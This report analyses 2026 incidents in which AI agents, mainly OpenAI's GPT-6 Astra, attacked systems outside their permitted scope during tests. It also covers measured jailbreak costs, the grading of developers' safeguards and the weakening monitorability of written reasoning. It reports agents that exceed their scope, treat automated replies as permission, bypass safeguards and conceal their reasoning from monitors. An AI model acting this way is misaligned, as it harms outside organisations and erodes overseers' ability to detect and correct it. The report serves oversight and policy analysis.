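AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection, so no agent escaped from a sandbox. It had also deliberately switched off the developers' classifiers. Other protections were missing because nobody had thought them necessary. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Its general security system raised the alarm only on 28 July, and staff then stopped everything within an hour. The agents had instructions about which simulated systems to attack, but OpenAI pointed out in its account that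 nobody had told them how they could and could not use the internet.

Some tasks also contained errors that made the intended solution look impossible. AISI doubts that this fully explains the behaviour, because agents sometimes went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet connection and disabled classifiers. He was surprised that AISI had set up the test that way. AISI partly agrees. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

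Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed incidents on the same day as AISI. A few days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude models got into the systems of three organisations during its own tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) explains that a configuration mistake had left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet. AISI, by contrast, had provided internet access on purpose, and OpenAI's agents had obtained it for themselves.

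### Why AISI's figures for Astra differ

AISI then tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations, where other AI models produced the responses of an imaginary internet and no real system was at risk. It looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that the eventual target will use. The published results seem to conflict:

| AISI result | Attacks outside the permitted scope |
|---|---|
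| Astra, in early September, when instructions did not mention internet use | 60 of 499 runs (12%) |
| Astra, in early September, when instructions prohibited internet use | 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) |
| Astra, on 28 September | 29.2% of runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, on 28 September | 6.3% of runs |
| GPT-5.5, on 28 September | None |

OpenAI published the first two figures in Astra's system card when it released the model, and Gooding explains how AISI obtained them in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The later figures come from what AISI calls a new evaluation, so the 29.2% is not a correction of the 12%.

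The increase probably occurred because the new scenarios gave the model more opportunity or encouragement to go beyond what it was allowed to do. A looser definition does not explain it, because the later figure covers only completed attacks, while the earlier one seems to include attempts. All the figures for Astra describe the same model under different conditions, and none is a general rate of misbehaviour.

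In the first set, explicit instructions cut the rate by a factor of 30. But even at 0.4%, 10,000 runs would include about 40 attacks, and METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July experiments. In the later evaluation, Astra also occasionally attacked simulated internet targets after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, but this is an improvement only if the system waits for a person to grant it. An automatic reply told Astra to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

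In OpenAI's tests, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to the company's announcement, as quoted by Gooding. In AISI's later simulations, Astra looked less safe than Sol. One possible explanation is that OpenAI had reduced the particular behaviour that caused the July incident without removing a more general tendency. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning to Astra's system card that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

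The main weakness of AISI's simulations is that Astra often noticed signs that the environment might not be real. A model that treats its targets as imaginary may attack more freely, which would make the figures too high. Gooding reports AISI's reply that other models have wrongly declared real environments to be simulated before attacking them. If so, a model's belief that its targets are imaginary can itself be dangerous.

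### Engineering mistakes or a warning?

In November 2026 the Breakthrough Journal published an essay by two writers who describe themselves as long-standing supporters of technological progress with no special expertise in AI. In their view, OpenAI's agents had learned to cheat in training because cheating earned rewards. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power, put them in a badly secured sandbox and switched off the safeguards it uses in its products.

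They see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in released models with reasonable safeguards. They compare these tests to test flights that push a prototype aircraft to its limits, and complain that people have exaggerated the results into a story of imminent catastrophe. They worry more about people misusing AI.

*AI's risks are no reason for panic*, a Bloomberg editorial published in The Korea Times, attributes the incidents mainly to oversight and engineering flaws that known security practices, such as ordinary sandbox controls and continuous monitoring, can reduce. Narayanan and Kapoor had also concluded that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face hack.

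OpenAI's account supports much of this. Staff let a suspicious test continue, and the company had not applied a monitor that might have caught the agents. Better engineering might have contained the agents, but it would not have made them less capable. They found flaws that the makers of the shared service did not know about, and hundreds of them coordinated an attack without human direction. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

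The comparison with test flights also leaves out who is put at risk. Engineers choose where to fly a prototype so that a crash will hurt as few people as possible. In July, the test harmed a company that had no part in it and did not know it was happening.

AISI draws a different conclusion from the same circumstances, warning that harm may come from capable agents in "an internal research or privileged-access setting" as well as from people who misuse released models. Developers have the newest models, run them in large numbers and have reasons to switch off their safeguards. An attack by these agents would harm its targets about as much whether or not the model had been released.

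In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. That is a personal opinion, and one incident cannot show whether another warning will come before something worse.

Even if all these incidents were engineering lapses, they make it more realistic to assume in a scenario that some safeguards will be missing, because three of the organisations with the most experience of these models made serious mistakes in the same summer. They add very little to the case for scenarios in which nobody can stop the system, because people did stop these agents, in AISI's case within an hour of the alarm.

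### Did every major incident happen in a test?

The Breakthrough Journal says that every high-profile incident involved models in settings explicitly designed to test their limits. This is true of the Hugging Face break-in and the incidents at AISI and Anthropic, but less true of the events that led up to them. The agent that first tried to break into OpenAI's shared service in May had been filling in a spreadsheet. Another agent was looking for a protein database. Both were in training, and nobody was testing their ability to hack.

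In September, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files. Help Net Security lists this among incidents that happened during testing but does not explain what the agent was supposed to be doing, so the case can't fairly be counted for or against the claim.

The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites during the summer. It again matters whether they did so in tests. In a further incident on 20 September, an agent got past internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot during a training run, according to the Press Trust of India. Training runs are a normal part of making a model, so the Breakthrough Journal's claim is true only if "test" includes most of what happens inside an AI company.

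It is easier to defend the narrower claim that none of the incidents with a clear published explanation involved a released product running with its standard safeguards. Some evidence counts against even this claim. OpenAI simulated 54,218 tasks in Codex, its coding tool, and Gooding reports that Astra's behaviour raised 34 of the more serious flags for misalignment, compared with 73 for Sol. In one case Astra used a credential it had found to read workplace messages, and in another it changed a script to bypass a safeguard. Astra's rate was only about one flag per 1,600 tasks, but the tasks were everyday programming.

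Misuse is a separate matter, and the Breakthrough Journal's emphasis on it looks reasonable. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported in December that an AI-assisted attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had blocked millions of people from many of its online benefit services for five days. The government had not said who was responsible.

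### Pauses, new rules and an accord

OpenAI stopped its ExploitGym tests on 20 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the internal model behind most of the attack, along with models derived from it. It later paused some of its frontier training for two weeks. OpenAI also barred its riskiest tests from reaching the internet, even indirectly, and began extending the monitoring of written reasoning to all work in which a model can use tools. It is developing a way to end a test automatically if staff do not respond to a page.

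AISI now requires its testers to justify internet access each time. It is adding checks that each task has a solution, and monitors that can block an action during a test.

In late September OpenAI paused training again. It said it would stop all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to the probing of government websites, while the Press Trust of India traced it to the 20 September training run.

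OpenAI also postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* attributes the decision to doubts about whether existing protections would be enough for future models. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI postponed the release because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. If that is right, OpenAI was responding to how the model behaved, not just to what it could do.

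On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, the Associated Press reported. The companies agreed to new internal controls, independent outside audits and broader oversight by their boards. The Bloomberg editorial advises against panic but supports regulation. It welcomes the accord as a start, and calls on Congress to clarify who is liable when a model harms outsiders and to require companies to disclose dangerous capabilities and incidents confidentially.

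Audits would be most useful if they covered models that companies use only internally, because one of these models was behind most of the Hugging Face attack. *AI 2027* described the same gap in coverage. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants outsiders to find out which safeguards were active in an incident, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and it could not answer these questions in its six days at OpenAI.

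### The December test

On 1 December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI again switched off the models' safeguards, but this time it also gave them no internet access. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it could finish, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

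A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. A similar mistake had let Claude attack real organisations in Anthropic's tests. In AISI's case, it made the result harder to interpret but endangered nobody, because the internet connection was off.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other reasons for caution. The network was small and had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems were responding to the attack. AISI had also turned off a standard Windows defence. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful run took about 15 hours and cost $168. A company with an alert security team might well notice an intruder in that time.

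Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, and that the tested models lacked the safeguards that public models have. It also told organisations that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date, and advised them to disconnect any system that does not need the internet.

OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before AISI published its results. The company replied that AISI had tested an earlier version, and that the public version had stricter safeguards against high-risk hacking requests. Those safeguards limit what customers can get the model to do, which is separate from whether the model keeps to its assigned task. The reported problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was that it did not keep to its task.

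## Whether safeguards on released models are built and hold

The models that attacked outsiders in the summer of 2026 ran without some of the protections that customers get. A company may not have built such protections into the models it releases, and those it has built may miss harmful requests, block harmless ones, or fail against a skilled attacker. The evidence on these problems is uneven, and much of it comes from the companies that sell the models.

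### Nine companies, graded

Some developers do build safeguards. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* reported that three leading developers had recently applied enhanced safeguards to their new models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for caution in AI development, published the broadest industry comparison, the *AI Safety Index*, in July 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents, test results and a survey of the companies.

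According to the Future of Life Institute, experts gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

These grades are experts' opinions of the companies and don't directly measure how well filters work. Fourteen of the indicators concern governance and information sharing, so a company can gain marks by being open about weak safeguards. The experts weighted the evidence using their own judgement, and at least two of them, Stuart Russell and David Krueger, had already argued publicly for stronger regulation. The ranking of the companies is probably more informative than the letter grades.

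In grading the companies, the Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had not published a full safety framework. xAI had published one, but the institute found no procedure connecting its thresholds to its release decisions. Even the companies with the highest grades had weakened their pledges to pause.

Safeguards are rarer still on specialised AI tools for biology. According to an account of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of 375 such tools found that only 3%, or about 11, had any safeguards. Of the highest-performing tools, 23% had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source, so about one in seven of the top tools was both. For these tools, a scenario that assumes no developer safeguards matches the actual product, although DNA companies may still screen orders.

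### Grok, before and after

xAI had already provided a clear example of a product released with weak safeguards. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people on the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. In mid-January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

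xAI announced that restriction within weeks of the outcry, so it could presumably have added it before release. The episode fits what Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about incentives. Anyone on X could see the images and knew which product had made them, so the company came under pressure at once. A chatbot that gives a would-be poisoner useful advice leaves no such public evidence, and its developer may feel little pressure until somebody is dead.

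Six months later, Grok's protections against that less visible kind of misuse were weak too. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the independent research non-profit FAR.AI, compares four leading models. FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as attacks that succeed on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or hacking. It ran the same 1,500 attacks on each model and estimated how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

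| Company | Overall grade in the *AI Safety Index* | Model that FAR.AI tested | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 (none found) |
| OpenAI | C | GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 (none found) |
| Google DeepMind | C | Gemini 3.1 Pro | About $278 |
| xAI | F | Grok 4.5 | About $58 |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the same grade in the index, even though the cost of defeating the safeguards on their models differs by a factor of at least fifty.

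Expert guidance made attacks on Grok and Gemini far more successful. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), 1,000 randomly assembled attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 18 for Gemini. Another 500 attacks, assembled with expert guidance, produced 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither method produced any for the other two models.

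FAR.AI calls its results "a floor, not a clean bill of health". It tested a selection of attacks, and an attack that worked on 70% of requests would not have counted as universal. But it points out that every weakness it found has a known defence, which other developers already use.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, reaches a compatible conclusion from different data. It compares models' general ability with their resistance to attack in a public competition. Ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The effort the developer had put into its defences mattered most, so a company cannot count on its next model being harder to misuse just because it is more capable.

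### What the filters stop, and whom they annoy

A developer could prevent all misuse by making its model refuse every request. A useful measurement of a filter therefore has to include how many legitimate customers it blocks, as well as how many attackers.

Anthropic published test results in early 2025 for a prototype of the classifiers it later used to protect Claude Opus 4. In its automated tests, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The share of ordinary conversations that the model refused rose by 0.38 percentage points.

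Blocking 0.38% of harmless requests sounds like a small drawback, but harmful requests are also rare. Suppose that 100 of every million requests would get dangerous help with a weapon if there were no classifier, and that the classifier stops 95 of them. At that rate, it would also block about 3,800 harmless requests, or 40 for each harmful one it stops. This is worthwhile if the harm is an epidemic and most of the blocked requests come from students who have to look something up elsewhere, but not if the harm is minor.

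For a similar reason, UK AISI suggests that a category of misuse may be easier to defend against when the knowledge it requires has few legitimate uses. Hacking knowledge has many legitimate uses, because people protecting a network ask much the same questions as people attacking it. Hugging Face had this problem when it tried to analyse the July break-in.

Newer figures are hard to find. OpenAI claims that Astra handles unsafe requests better than its predecessor while refusing fewer harmless ones, but its safety overview gives no numbers. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic warned in a November 2026 paper that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

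All these figures and claims come from developers. Only they can see what customers ask, so outsiders can't work out what share of real misuse the filters stop.

One large count from outside the companies measures deliberate attacks rather than ordinary use. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models, which led to more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. Attackers broke every model's safeguards at least once. If each harmful behaviour came from a separate attempt, about one attempt in 29 succeeded. At that rate, if attempts were independent, a person would have an even chance of succeeding within 20 tries.

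### Astra's written reasoning

Filters mainly guard against harmful requests. Developers also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, to catch misbehavior that nobody asked for.

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that this safeguard worked less well on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote and less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the company's monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage without them detecting it. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking text.

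Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives some figures from Astra's system card. OpenAI asked its models to change their written reasoning in particular ways and measured how often they succeeded. In reasoning of medium length, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1%, and the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. A high score is a concern because a model that can shape its reasoning on request could also shape it to mislead a monitor. Astra sometimes wrote much less reasoning when OpenAI merely told it that its reasoning was being monitored. In some successful simulated attacks it wrote none, so a monitor could examine only its actions.

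OpenAI stresses that the findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks rules less often than Sol overall. This is some reassurance about Astra's usual behavior but very little about the monitor, which is meant to catch a model that does break rules. *Astra is hard to monitor* also quotes the system card, in which OpenAI reports decreases on its standard tests of monitorability. Those tests include conditions in which OpenAI did not encourage evasion.

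The decline also makes some of the good news harder to interpret. In OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks, Astra raised about half as many serious flags as Sol. Suppose two models each misbehave 100 times, and a monitor catches 70 cases from the first but only 35 from the second. The number of flags would halve even though the second model behaved no better. There is no evidence that this explains Astra's result, and Astra also did better in the tests modelled on the July break-in, which measured what the models did. But a count of flags is useful for comparing two models only if the monitor catches the same share of misbehaviour in each.

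Unusually, outsiders have also examined this problem. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on UK AISI's tests of leading models before release. It finds that many of the properties that make a model easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected in May. Astra is therefore unlikely to be an isolated case.

OpenAI now monitors Astra whenever customers let it use tools. The company is also studying other methods, including some that examine a model's internal activity and might still work if the model writes nothing down.

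### How long an expert needs

UK AISI's testers pose as attackers and try to get forbidden answers out of models before and after release. By late 2025, they had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested. The answers they obtained this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

AISI tested the safeguards of two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert could defeat both, but the earlier system took 10 minutes and the later one took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

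The British government announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that "huge strides are being made". That seems fair for the best-defended systems, but the headline comparison consists of two tests on two unnamed systems, in one of the subjects that companies defend most heavily. UK AISI found much less progress elsewhere. Basic, widely available attacks still defeated some very recent models, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Attacks defeated open-weight models quickly, as one would expect.

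Hours of expert effort may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool would need much less skill and patience than the seven-hour figure suggests.

FAR.AI's failure to defeat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is consistent with AISI's record. FAR.AI searched through combinations of publicly documented techniques, whereas AISI's experts could study a particular system and invent new attacks for it. Together, the results suggest that the best safeguards now resist standard attacks, but that it would be unwise to expect them to resist a specialist.

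AISI needs access to new models to keep extending its record. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that AISI tested Astra before release but did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. AISI reportedly did not get Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna either, because the White House wanted American authorities to test them first. Those authorities may test the models well, but a trend is hard to follow when the tester changes and may not publish the results.

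### An espionage campaign that used Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a serious safeguard failure in real use. It believed a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. It detected the campaign in mid-September. Over the next ten days it investigated, closed the accounts it identified and notified the affected organisations.

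Claude's training to refuse failed, since Claude carried out much of the attack. Monitoring worked, but too late for some victims. Claude's errors also held the attackers back, though nobody had designed them as a safeguard. It sometimes invented findings, including login details that did not work, so people had to check what it told them. Attackers will lose this handicap as models become more reliable.

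Nearly everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, and security researchers complained that it had released too little technical detail for others to check its account. The case also can't show how often monitoring succeeds, because the public wouldn't hear about any campaigns that Anthropic failed to detect.

### Who is trying to get through

These results don't support using one assumption about safeguards for all released models and users. Assuming no safeguards greatly overstates the danger when a curious teenager asks a well-defended chatbot how to make a nerve agent. The assumption is much more accurate for AISI's testers, who get nearly the same answers as they would from an unprotected model.

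How much the safeguards reduce the total risk depends on which people they stop. Suppose 1,000 people want help to cause a disaster:

| Group (all figures invented) | Number of people | Share that safeguards stop | Chance that each causes a disaster with the model's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up after one refusal | 900 | 100% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Keep trying for a while | 90 | 80% | 1 in 10,000 |
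| Can defeat any safeguard | 10 | 0% | 1 in 100 |

The safeguards stop 972 of the 1,000 people but reduce the expected number of disasters by only about 14%, because the people they miss include the ten who are by far the most dangerous. If everyone were equally dangerous, the reduction would be 97%.

The real figure depends on whether people who are good at defeating safeguards are also good at causing harm. In hacking they may well be, since both take technical skill and persistence. In biology the link is probably weaker, because someone who can trick a chatbot may be hopeless in a laboratory, and a trained virologist needs the chatbot less. The case for relying on a model's safeguards is therefore stronger for a novice working with a virus than for a state's hackers. For the hackers, it would be prudent to assume that the model will comply and to count only monitoring and the victims'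 own defences as protection.

Once an expert has found a universal jailbreak, a novice who gets hold of it does not have to repeat the seven hours of work. A developer can fix a model that runs on its own computers, so protection against novices depends partly on how quickly the developer learns of a new attack and responds.

An attacker can also choose between models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's defences in FAR.AI's test would not have stopped someone who took the same request to Grok, as long as Grok was capable enough to help. An estimate of the risk to the public should therefore start from the least protected model that is capable enough to help an attacker. A company can reasonably count its own safeguards when estimating the harm that its own model will cause, but that estimate may be very different from the risk to the public.

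A model that tries to deceive its developer is a different kind of adversary. Astra sometimes wrote less once it knew about the monitoring, even when nobody had told it to evade detection. This does not prove that it intended to deceive, but before giving such a model an important job, it is sensible to ask whether the other safeguards would be enough if its written reasoning revealed nothing.

Even where safeguards hold, their effect may be temporary. UK AISI points out that the cost of building a model with a given ability has historically fallen quickly, so more developers can reach that ability and some of them will not safeguard it. Strong safeguards on the leading models delay the moment when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". It reduces harm to the extent that hospitals, DNA companies and software firms use the time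 to strengthen their defences.
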